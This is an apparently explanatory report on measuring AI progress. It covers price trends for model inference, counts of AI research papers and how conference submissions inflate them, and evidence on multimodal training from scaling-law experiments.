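Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the second kind of price. They recovered old token prices from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and always took the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens that each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The three tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The team then fitted

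log(price of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The value of c gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would not choose it.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
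|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in prices. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

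Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and his co-authors explain how this can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If a given amount of inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, reaching the new record costs 10 times more. The analysis of frontier models used only five to seven record-holders per test, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the rate.

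Rising benchmark scores can partly reflect higher spending on each answer. Among the best-value models, progress on GPQA-Diamond was about half as fast once the team held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests.

### The average price of capability

Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest models, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the whole market, like one a statistical office might use. The index links 21,024 posted token prices to a capability scale made from 4,605 test scores.

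The usual way to build such an index is to follow the same products from month to month. By that method, token prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows existing products misses the improvement. Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for quality and removes it:

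log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a given level of capability. Its logarithm fell by 0.51 a year, a decline of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two of the eighteen months, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano arrived, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The estimated yearly fall ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how errors in the capability scale are handled and whether the index includes six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing those tests barely changed the ranking of the models but did change the distances between them, which the index depends on.

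Zhu's first version, from August 2026, estimated that prices fell about 52% a year. Its last month of prices came from a different source, and the switch created a drop that did not reflect market prices. The median change among models priced in both July and August was zero. The November revision ends the series in July. It also withdraws a result on price per completed task. For that result, Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to every earlier month, and the estimates range from a clear fall to a clear rise.

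Zhu describes a report by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that tracks the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance, across models and reasoning settings. They find that this cost has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study that calculated the expected cost of one correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

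| What is priced | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| A token from the same model | falls 7% |
| A token at constant capability, market average | falls about 40% (1.7-fold) |
| A test at a constant score, best-value models | falls about 5- to 12-fold |
| A given level of performance by the cheapest route | falls about 13-fold |
| A test on the record-holding model | rises 3- to 18-fold |

The 1.7-fold and 13-fold estimates differ mostly because the studies measured different things. A market average includes many models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would not choose. The studies also cover different periods, and the Epoch estimate includes the rapid price falls of 2023. The level of capability may also matter, since the market average matches the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest scores.

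### What a rising budget or a falling price signals

Capital spending shows what companies and their investors expect. Five firms' capital spending equalled 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025, although some of the money went abroad, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The spending came to $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion the firms' operations brought in, and this was the first such shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

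Capital spending would also surge if investors were wrong about AI, so high spending is at most weak evidence that they are right. Investors disagree about whether the spending will last. In a November 2026 survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large firms to announce a spending cut within six months. According to Understanding AI, the case for a bubble has weakened because AI companies' revenue has more than kept up with investment. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that nobody knows how the technology will turn into economic value.

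A cut would also be ambiguous. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies delivered capacity late.

User prices affect adoption more directly than training costs do, since a firm deciding whether to use AI compares its price with that of the alternative. But a price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller margin or a loss. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its newest models to win business customers in the same year that it had a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion on sales of about $10 billion. That loss includes research, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells inference below cost. Anthropic's gross margin of about 40% in 2025 suggests that its customers paid more than the cost of the computing they used.

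Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition and technology on prices by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies rent these models out, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. On GPQA-Diamond, open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices in general. On AIME, they fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for prices in general. That would leave a factor of 2.5 a year for shrinking margins and other commercial causes, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. A forecaster who wants to extend a price trend should start from the open-weight rate, because technical gains can continue for years after sellers have no margin left to cut.

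### Choosing a series

| Question | Series to follow |
|---|---|
| How many organisations could train a model of a given quality? | Fixed-capability training cost |
| Can the leading developers afford larger runs? | Their compute spending, compared with their income and funding |
| How much growth do investors expect? | Capital spending, compared with operating cash flow |
| When will firms use AI for a particular job? | Price per completed task at a fixed standard, with checking included |
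| Who can afford the best available model? | Price of running the record-holding model |
| How much real output do AI services add to GDP? | Quality-adjusted price index for the whole market |

The choice of rate can change a forecast by years. Epoch AI imagines a programming job that an AI can first do for $50,000. If a human would do it for $2,000, the price has to fall 25-fold before a firm would switch. That takes about 17 months if prices fall tenfold each year, two years if they fall fivefold, and more than six years if they fall 40% a year, as in Zhu's index. The faster rates are the better guide here, because the firm can pick the cheapest model that does the job, and prices have fallen fastest for the most demanding work. But those rates come from tests that a computer can mark, and a forecast for a real job needs monthly measurements of token use, failures and checking time on that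 job.

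## Counting AI papers and correcting the count

Research papers are easier to track than companies' budgets, but there is no agreed count of AI papers. The number doubles every one to eleven years depending on the series, and much of that variation comes from differences in what people counted.

### From a database to a growth rate

An analyst has to choose a database, define an AI paper, remove duplicates and compare the growth with that of science as a whole.

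The best-known series comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers, authors and institutions, and counts English-language AI publications within computer science, so it would exclude most biology papers that use neural networks. The preprint server arXiv also misses papers, because it holds only those that authors choose to post there, usually before peer review. Conference submissions cover a small part of the field, but organisers publish them quickly and with exact dates.

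To decide which papers are about AI, an analyst can search for keywords, rely on the subject codes that authors or editors assign, or run a program that classifies each paper. Keyword lists miss papers because vocabulary changes. A list written in 2012 would not include "large language model", and a list written today would exaggerate growth because it would miss some of the terms used in 2012. Stanford HAI uses a program that compares each title and abstract with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. The program looks for exact matches, infers related topics from the meaning of the words, and then discards topics that don't fit the rest.

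A paper can have several topic labels, so a topic's share of labels can be much smaller than its share of papers. The ten topics that Stanford HAI charts for 2024 have about 529,000 labels across 258,000 papers. When Stanford HAI says machine learning accounts for 37% of AI research, it means 37% of those labels. About 196,000 papers, or 76% of the total, have the machine-learning label.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), Kerstin Hötte and co-authors tested how the definition of AI affects the count of AI patents. They classified American patents from 1990 to 2019 by keywords, by citations of scientific papers, and by the separate methods of the World Intellectual Property Organization and the US Patent and Trademark Office. AI's share of all patents ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the method.

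Duplicates arise because authors often post a preprint, present the work at a conference and later publish a longer version in a journal. OpenAlex tries to merge these versions but can miss a match when the title changes. For 2024, Stanford HAI's chart shows 124,000 papers in journals, 62,000 at conferences, 63,000 in repositories such as arXiv and about 15,000 in other forms. These add up to 264,000, about 6,000 more than the total Stanford HAI reports. Stanford HAI also writes that 62.8% of the papers were in journals, but its chart implies 48%. These discrepancies don't change the long-run trend much, but they are large compared with a single year's growth.

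Finally, science as a whole is growing. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, in *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), estimated that the number of publications has risen by about 4.1% a year over the long run. AI papers in the Stanford series grew by 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024. At these rates, AI's share of publications would grow by about 4.5% a year (1.088 divided by 1.041) and double in about 16 years.

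The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. The 2026 edition puts the share at 40.9% for 2024. If the two editions are comparable, the share stopped rising in 2024 after nearly doubling in ten years.

### Doubling times from one year to eleven

The Stanford series rises from 102,000 papers in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Its annual growth rate, calculated as (last value ÷ first value)^(1/years) − 1, is 8.8%. The period is eleven years, though people sometimes call it a decade, and using ten years in the formula would raise the rate to 9.7%. Growth in 2024 was only 6.3%.

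Conference submissions have grown much faster. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the three leading general conferences on machine learning. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, up from 11,672 in 2025. The 2025 figure may include invalid papers that the 2026 figure excludes, in which case growth was slightly faster than these figures suggest. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 24,661 submissions to the main track, about double the previous year's 12,107. NeurIPS's main track received 21,575, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rose by 24% to 16,092, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

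Mario Krenn and co-authors estimated in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 that the monthly number of AI papers on arXiv was doubling about every 23 months.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science, Stanford HAI | 2023–2024 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| The same series | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| CVPR submissions | 2025–2026 | 24% | 3.2 years |
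| NeurIPS submissions | 2017–2025 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| arXiv papers, Krenn and co-authors | to the early 2020s | 44% | 1.9 years |
| ICLR submissions | 2025–2026 | 67% | 1.3 years |
| ICML submissions | 2025–2026 | 104% | 1 year |

The arXiv series partly measures a change in publishing habits. If researchers who once published only in journals start posting preprints, arXiv grows even if they do no more research. The conference figures cover a small and unusually fashionable part of the field. The latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML accepted 17,197 papers between them, about 7% as many as Stanford HAI counted for all of 2024. Conferences' share of AI publications has fallen since 2013, from 36.6% to 23.8%. The 8.8% figure is the better guide to the volume of AI research as a whole. A forecaster who quotes a doubling every year or two should say that it describes arXiv or a few conferences.

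Even within one conference, the rate depends on the period. Readers can easily check this up to 2024 in Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a community record of NeurIPS submissions.

| Period | Submissions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 1,219 to 1,678 | 8% | 8.7 years |
| 2014–2020 | 1,678 to 9,467 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 2020–2023 | 9,467 to 12,345 | 9% | 7.8 years |
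| 2023–2025 | 12,345 to 21,575 | 32% | 2.5 years |

The slow period from 2020 to 2023 included the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The earlier boom began after neural networks won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Submissions seem to have risen after AI became more capable, as new people entered the field. However, the pandemic may explain some of the slowdown, and two episodes are limited evidence. Submissions could still rise before economic growth does, but anyone following AI products would already know about the advances.

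The tracker undercounts submissions for 2025. It shows 5,526, a fall of 65%, when submissions actually reached a record, because it leaves out rejected papers whose authors did not agree to make them public. The table uses the organisers' figure for 2025 instead.

The count for 2026 will be hard to compare with these because of a dispute over American sanctions. The NeurIPS handbook for that year barred submissions from people and institutions under certain sanctions. The China Computer Federation then called for a boycott, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. NeurIPS apologised and changed the text. If submissions fell at NeurIPS but rose elsewhere, the most likely explanation would be that Chinese researchers had sent their work to other conferences.

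### Incentives and resubmission

The boycott also shows how much career rules influence publication. The China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations and would stop accepting applications for funds to attend. It expected researchers to respond to what counts towards funding and promotion. Universities that reward the number of papers create the same incentive less visibly, encouraging researchers to publish sooner or in more places.

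Resubmission inflates conference counts more directly. Let n be the number of new papers in each round, a the share that a conference accepts and r the share of rejected papers that authors send in again. Once the flow has settled, the number of submissions is

S = n / (1 − r(1 − a))

If 25% of submissions are accepted and authors resubmit 60% of rejected papers, S is 1.8n. If they start to resubmit 80%, S rises to 2.5n, a 38% increase in submissions with no increase in new papers.

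The three conferences have staggered deadlines, so authors can resubmit a paper rejected by one to the next. NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 together received 65,761 submissions. If authors had resubmitted every rejected paper to the next conference, there would be only about 35,300 different papers: the 24,661 sent to ICML and the 10,645 that the other two had already accepted. The true number is between 35,300 and 65,761. At ICLR, authors also withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision and presumably submitted many of them elsewhere.

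Counting only accepted papers removes the repeats but not the inflation. Organisers have tended to accept a fairly stable share of submissions, between 20% and 26% at NeurIPS since 2017, so when submissions rise for any reason, the number of accepted papers rises too.

### Papers written with language models

Keigo Kusumegi and co-authors measured the effect of language models on researchers' output in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025). They analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They estimated when each author began to write with a language model from the wording of abstracts. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of authors who showed no sign of using one. Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field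 and the author's background.

The study was observational, so some adopters may have been going to write more anyway. Its detection method could also miss authors who heavily edited the model's text. Still, the effect appeared across fields. A second finding suggests that the additional papers were not all as good as the old ones. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without a language model, but with a worse chance in papers written with one.

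If half of all researchers adopted the tools and each of them then wrote a third more papers, the total would rise by a sixth, equal to almost two years of growth at the Stanford series' long-run rate. The increase would happen only once, but because adoption takes several years, it would look like faster growth during that time.

The Stanford series shows no such jump, and its growth slowed in 2024. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the database was changing and papers can take a long time to reach a journal. The share of papers with no known country rose to 39.3% that year, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the records.

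Programs can now generate entire papers as well as help people write them. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 an ICLR workshop accepted a paper by a system called AI Scientist-v2, the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review.

Conferences and arXiv have changed their rules in response. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the result. Its organisers also ran software that checked every submission's references against databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example over foreign titles that authors had translated, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper with confirmed invented references without further review. These were among the 779 papers, about 4% of the valid total, that it turned away on procedural or content grounds.

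NeurIPS (2026) went further for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. People must write the text and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, though they may still use it in the underlying research. The organisers decided to ask for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions, 12.7% of the position paper track. At the end of October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators had been receiving large numbers of these papers, which are quick to produce with language models.

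AI therefore now raises the paper count that forecasters use to predict AI's effects, while rules against its use lower that count. If language models make papers quicker to write, the count will rise whether or not an economic transformation is coming, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. The extra output shows that AI can save researchers time, but measuring their working hours directly would give better evidence. A cautious analyst would treat the counts up to 2022 and after it as separate series, and would not assume that a change in slope between them reflects a change in the amount of research.

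### Unpublished work and falling yields

Industry wrote 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors had a known affiliation, and universities wrote 68.1%. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, industry produced 91.6% and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI, which uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A count of papers therefore mostly measures academic work, while companies build nearly all of the models that might change the economy.

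Companies also appear to be sharing less of their work. Their papers made up 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications from 2022 but only 6 of the 100 from 2024, though newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. If a laboratory stops publishing, the paper count falls, perhaps when its research is becoming most valuable.

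The other problem is that a given amount of research may yield less over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it. In its best-known case, computer chips, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, it halved roughly every 13 years.

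If AI research behaved like chip research, effort would have to grow by about 7% a year to keep the rate of progress constant. The Stanford count grew by 8.8% a year, which would leave less than 2 percentage points to speed progress up. The 6.3% growth in 2024 would not be enough to keep the rate constant. This comparison is only illustrative, because papers are a rough measure of effort and nobody has established that AI follows the same path as chips. AI researchers also have far more computing power each year, so progress can continue even if each person contributes less.

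### Shares, patents and job advertisements

Counting AI papers outside computer science is a better way to judge whether AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, because it measures how much other fields are using AI methods. Stanford HAI counts AI-related papers in the natural sciences using Web of Science, a commercial database. It found 63,547 in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, a rise of 26%. At that rate, the number would double in three years.

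| Field | AI-related papers, 2025 | Share of the field's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | about 33,000 | 5.8% |
| Life sciences | about 29,000 | 6.5% |
| Earth science | about 20,500 | 8.8% |
| All natural sciences, without double counting | about 80,150 | 6.8% |

All of these shares were below 1% in 2010, so the share for the natural sciences has grown by at least 14% a year. That is three times the rate calculated above for AI papers relative to all science. Growth in the last year was similar across the fields, at 23% to 28%.

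A share is also inflated less than a count if language models help every scientist write more, because AI papers and other papers both increase. Some inflation would remain if the scientists who use AI in their research are also the most eager to write with it. A paper can also mention AI without having gained anything from it. Stanford HAI warns that the number of papers that mention AI does not measure the quality of discovery, and notes that experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries.

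Patents bring the measure closer to products. When a patent cites an earlier one, it leaves a record that one invention drew on another. Economists often measure how widely an invention spreads by its generality:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is the share of later citations that comes from one technical field. If every citation comes from a single field, generality is 0. If the citations divide equally among ten fields, it is 0.9.

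Hötte and her co-authors used their four sets of patents to test whether AI has the rapid growth, generality and tendency to prompt inventions elsewhere that mark a general-purpose technology. The keyword method found the fewest patents, but they showed the strongest growth and generality. The American patent office's method found the most patents, and they showed the weakest general-purpose features. An analyst could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for AI as a general-purpose technology by changing the definition of an AI patent. Patents are also a slow measure, because offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing and citations take years to build up. Much of the lead time has gone before the measure is reliable.

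Job advertisements are available much sooner. Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used them in *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023), partly because earlier methods had identified general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. They used online advertisements to compare demand for skills in a range of emerging technologies, looking at how widely that demand spread across industries and whether employers wanted the skills for research. Machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology by their criteria.

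The paper applied one method to many technologies, so a general boom in job advertisements for technical staff would not by itself have produced the result. The result is better evidence of breadth than a rising number of AI papers. But it doesn't show that employers filled the jobs or that the new staff raised output, and employers may add a fashionable term to an advertisement without needing the skill. A general-purpose technology can also spread widely, as electricity did, without raising growth to anywhere near 20% a year. Evidence that machine learning is such a technology therefore supports a forecast of broad economic effects much more than a forecast of explosive growth.

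### Does the count track the research workforce?

Defenders of paper counts can reply that somebody has to do the research and write it up, whatever inflates the counts. A large and lasting rise would then show that more people are working on AI, even if it is weak evidence of how much each of them achieves.

Conference attendance gives rough, partial support for the reply. ICML had 2,429 participants in 2017 and a little over 8,000 in 2025, growth of about 16% a year. NeurIPS submissions grew by 27% a year over the same period. If ICML attendance follows the size of the workforce, more people account for about three-fifths of the growth in submissions on a logarithmic scale, and more submissions per person account for the rest.

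However, attendance is a poor measure of the workforce because it also depends on visas, travel budgets and the size of the hall. In-person attendance more than doubled to 20,456 in 2026, when ICML met in Seoul, but the number of AI researchers is very unlikely to have grown that much in a year. Including 2026 would raise attendance growth to 27% a year and make it appear to match the growth in submissions perfectly. Since the result changes with the choice of final year, there is good reason not to rely on either endpoint.

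A count of distinct authors would be a more direct measure. It would not change when researchers resubmit a paper or use a language model to write three papers instead of two. But it would still include people who added their names without doing much of the work, and leave out most of the staff of companies that do not publish.

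## Measuring multimodal training

Multimodal training, which adds images, sound, video and robot actions to text, is harder to measure than training costs or paper counts because it has no natural unit. Analysts can easily count multimodal models, but the count is not very informative. Better measures require careful experiments or information that developers do not disclose.

### How one model learns from several kinds of data

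A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and the same method works for anything a program can turn into a sequence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a small neural network to turn each image into 1,024 tokens by dividing it into a grid and replacing every cell with one of 8,192 visual patterns. Another network turned speech into 50 tokens a second, chosen from 2,000 sounds. The main model treats these tokens as extra words in its vocabulary, so it can learn how words and pictures tend to follow one another.

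Replacing image patches with entries from a fixed list loses detail, so some newer models take in each patch as a set of numbers. Some of these models predict only the text that goes with the images. Others also learn to produce images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single model at Meta and New York University on text, captioned images and video sampled at one frame a second. The model predicted text token by token and used diffusion for images.

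Robot actions are already numbers, such as the distance to move or the angle of a joint. Tong and colleagues wrote navigation commands as ordinary text, and the model predicted the camera view after the move. A robot's controller instead takes in camera images and outputs movements. The controller in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) outputs movements in blocks of 50 steps, with 25 numbers for each step.

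Developers can combine text and images in two ways. In late fusion, they take a finished language model and a separately trained image network, connect them with a small extra layer and continue training on images with text. In native training, they train one model on both from the start. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that late fusion is still the dominant approach because it reuses models that developers have already paid for.

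*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), by Mustafa Shukor and co-authors, compared native models with late-fusion models. Native models did better with the same number of parameters and with the same training compute. The gap narrowed considerably as the text part of the late-fusion models grew. Native models had to train for longer to match late-fusion models that started from already trained parts. A developer can therefore sell a model that reads images well without training it on all types of data from the start.

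### More data, and different tasks

Developers may turn to other data because they are running short of text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens. The datasets used to train language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that pace the largest runs could use up the stock before 2030. Epoch AI suggests that images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more. At the same growth rate, a tenfold increase would delay running out by 2.3 years.

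Epoch AI gives no separate figures for images and video, and stresses that nobody knows how to convert them into an equivalent amount of text. The table illustrates the problem with an hour of a filmed lecture, assuming that the lecturer speaks 150 words a minute. The lower rate for sound comes from *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), and the higher rate and the image size come from Aghajanyan and colleagues.

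| What the analyst counts | Tokens in one hour |
|---|---|
| The transcript | about 12,000 |
| Sound, at 40 to 50 tokens a second | 144,000 to 180,000 |
| Pictures, at one frame a second | 3.7 million |
| Pictures, at 24 frames a second | 88 million |

The number of tokens in the stock of video depends on the chosen frame rate. At 24 frames a second, most of the tokens would add almost no new information, since each frame closely resembles the one before it.

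When text is limited, developers can also train on it up to about four times with little loss of value. Khandelwal and colleagues found that images and sound lose value faster when repeated. A second pass over the same image data was worth 63% as much as new data, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%. A third pass over sound was worth 43%. They suspect that some of this drop comes from their choice of model, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

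Text written by models could relieve the shortage instead. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. If such text is good enough for training, developers won't need images to keep expanding their datasets.

Multimodal training is also worth watching because it could let AI do a wider range of work, above all physical work. A written guide to folding a shirt leaves out the grip, the angle of the wrist and what to do when a sleeve slips, while a recording of a robot or a person folding one contains much of this. The wider range of work is a better reason than the extra data to treat multimodal training as a signal, because extra data would only let existing trends continue, whereas machines that do physical work could change how fast the economy grows.

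### Counting multimodal models

The simplest measure is the number of multimodal models that developers release. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from the investment firm BOND, uses Epoch AI's data to show that yearly releases of large multimodal models rose by 1,150% in two years. The chart's scale ends at 25 models, so the rise was probably from 2 to 25.

"Large" here means that training took more than 10^23 operations. On H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and rented for $3 an hour, that many operations cost about $200,000. As training gets cheaper, more developers pass this fixed threshold, so the number of large models that accept images would rise even if their proportion stayed the same.

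Whether the leading models accept images is no longer a useful signal, though it was when few of them did. Nearly every frontier model now accepts images, and the next one almost certainly will too, whether or not a transformation is coming, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Image input also doesn't show whether a model used native multimodal training or late fusion. A stricter test, such as whether a general model can control a robot, would be informative until most models passed it too.

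### The share of training data that isn't text

A developer that devotes a third of its training data to video and robot recordings is more committed to multimodal training than one that adds a few captioned photographs. The share of non-text data should therefore measure that commitment better than a count of multimodal models, but it depends on how the developer converts data into tokens. For example, if a dataset has 100 billion text tokens and 30 million images, the non-text share is 24% at 1,024 tokens an image but 13% at 512.

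The best share of non-text tokens also depends on what the developer is building. Khandelwal and colleagues used their results to plan a mixture for a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the developer cares equally about text, images and sound, about 35% of those tokens should be non-text. A company that mainly sells a coding assistant would presumably choose a lower share, so the share is better evidence of a company's plans than of its success.

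Forecasters also cannot see this figure for most of the models they care about. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training datasets for several of their most compute-intensive models. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the details of multimodal training as trade secrets. Outsiders can still estimate a model's training compute, but they have no comparable way to estimate what was in its data. Some developers do publish their data mixtures, but their models may not be typical of frontier models.

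Even a published share would leave out whether the different kinds of data are paired with each other. Using small models and simple tasks, Ma and Narayanan (2026) showed why this matters in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*. In one task, a model saw one digit, heard another, and had to give the last digit of their sum. Extra pictures without sound, or sound without pictures, did not improve this skill. The model learned nothing about the sum until it had trained on roughly 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Models trained on two datasets with the same shares of images and sound could therefore learn very different things.

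### Does one kind of data help with another?

If training on video made a model better at reasoning in text, that would be evidence of broader ability. A test of this has to compare models trained with and without video using equal compute, because otherwise the model trained on video has also had more training.

Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed the first general law for such mixtures, after more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For two equally large sets of data, *i* and *j*, the law is

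error on the mixture = average error of two separate models − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the cost of making them share one model. The team fitted all five constants separately for each pair of data types. The cost shrinks as the model and the dataset grow, so a combination that hurts a small model can help a large one.

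For speech and text, the law predicted that the benefit of training on both together would overtake the harm at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it beat separate models for speech and text. This tested the law's prediction on a larger model than those used to fit it, but the team tested only one pair of data types at that size.

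In more recent experiments, images look less promising as a substitute for text. Wu and colleagues trained native models on different mixtures and calculated how much total compute each mixture needed to predict text as well as a text-only model. The last column below, derived from their figures, is the text compute each mixture saves divided by the compute it uses on multimodal data.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute for equal text prediction | Text compute saved per unit of multimodal compute |
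|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

Multimodal data appeared to be between a third and a half as useful as text for training, but it included captions and whole illustrated documents, and the text in them may account for all of that benefit.

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested this by training pairs of models on identical text, in the same order and with the same compute. One model in each pair saw the images, and the other got blank padding of the same length. The two predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with an average difference of 0.006%. The multimodal data in the earlier experiment therefore probably helped because of its text, and the images did little or nothing to relieve a shortage of text.

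Khandelwal and colleagues even found that images interfered with learning text. They fitted a law to 268 training runs, in which

effective tokens = distinct tokens × repetition factor × exp(sum of v × h)

Here h is the share of the mixture that comes from another kind of data, and v measures how much that data helps or hurts. For the effect of images on text, v was −0.558. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, h is 0.091 and the text has the effect of only about 950 billion tokens. Images hurt the learning of sound even more, while sound had no clear effect on text or images.

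The experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Khandelwal and colleagues' models had to predict both images and text, while Wu and colleagues' models predicted only text. Khandelwal and colleagues found a similar split in the effect of text on images, with text helping their models to understand images but hurting their ability to generate them. Tong and colleagues' model also generated images, yet it still predicted text about as well as a text-only model after video was added to its training. But their model processed text and images partly in separate sets of parameters. It also received 520 billion multimodal tokens on top of the same amount of text, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at equal compute.

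There is better evidence that training on data other than text teaches models new skills. In *More Than Seeing*, models trained on images improved most consistently at finding locations, navigating and planning, even though the test questions contained only text. Their gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent.

Tong and colleagues also found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. Similarly, 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video gave better navigation than 100 billion of navigation data alone. In a further test that kept the total at 200 billion tokens, results were competitive even when navigation data made up only 1% of the mixture. If this holds for other physical skills, developers could make up for scarce robot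 recordings with ordinary video.

These experiments are hard to inflate, but they are expensive and use models far smaller than frontier models. Khandelwal and colleagues' largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them for each token. A forecaster has to assume that the results also hold for much larger models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on those models.

### Success at physical tasks

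The strongest of the four measures is whether robots improve at physical tasks as they train on more data, because success at a task is closer to useful work than a lower prediction error is.

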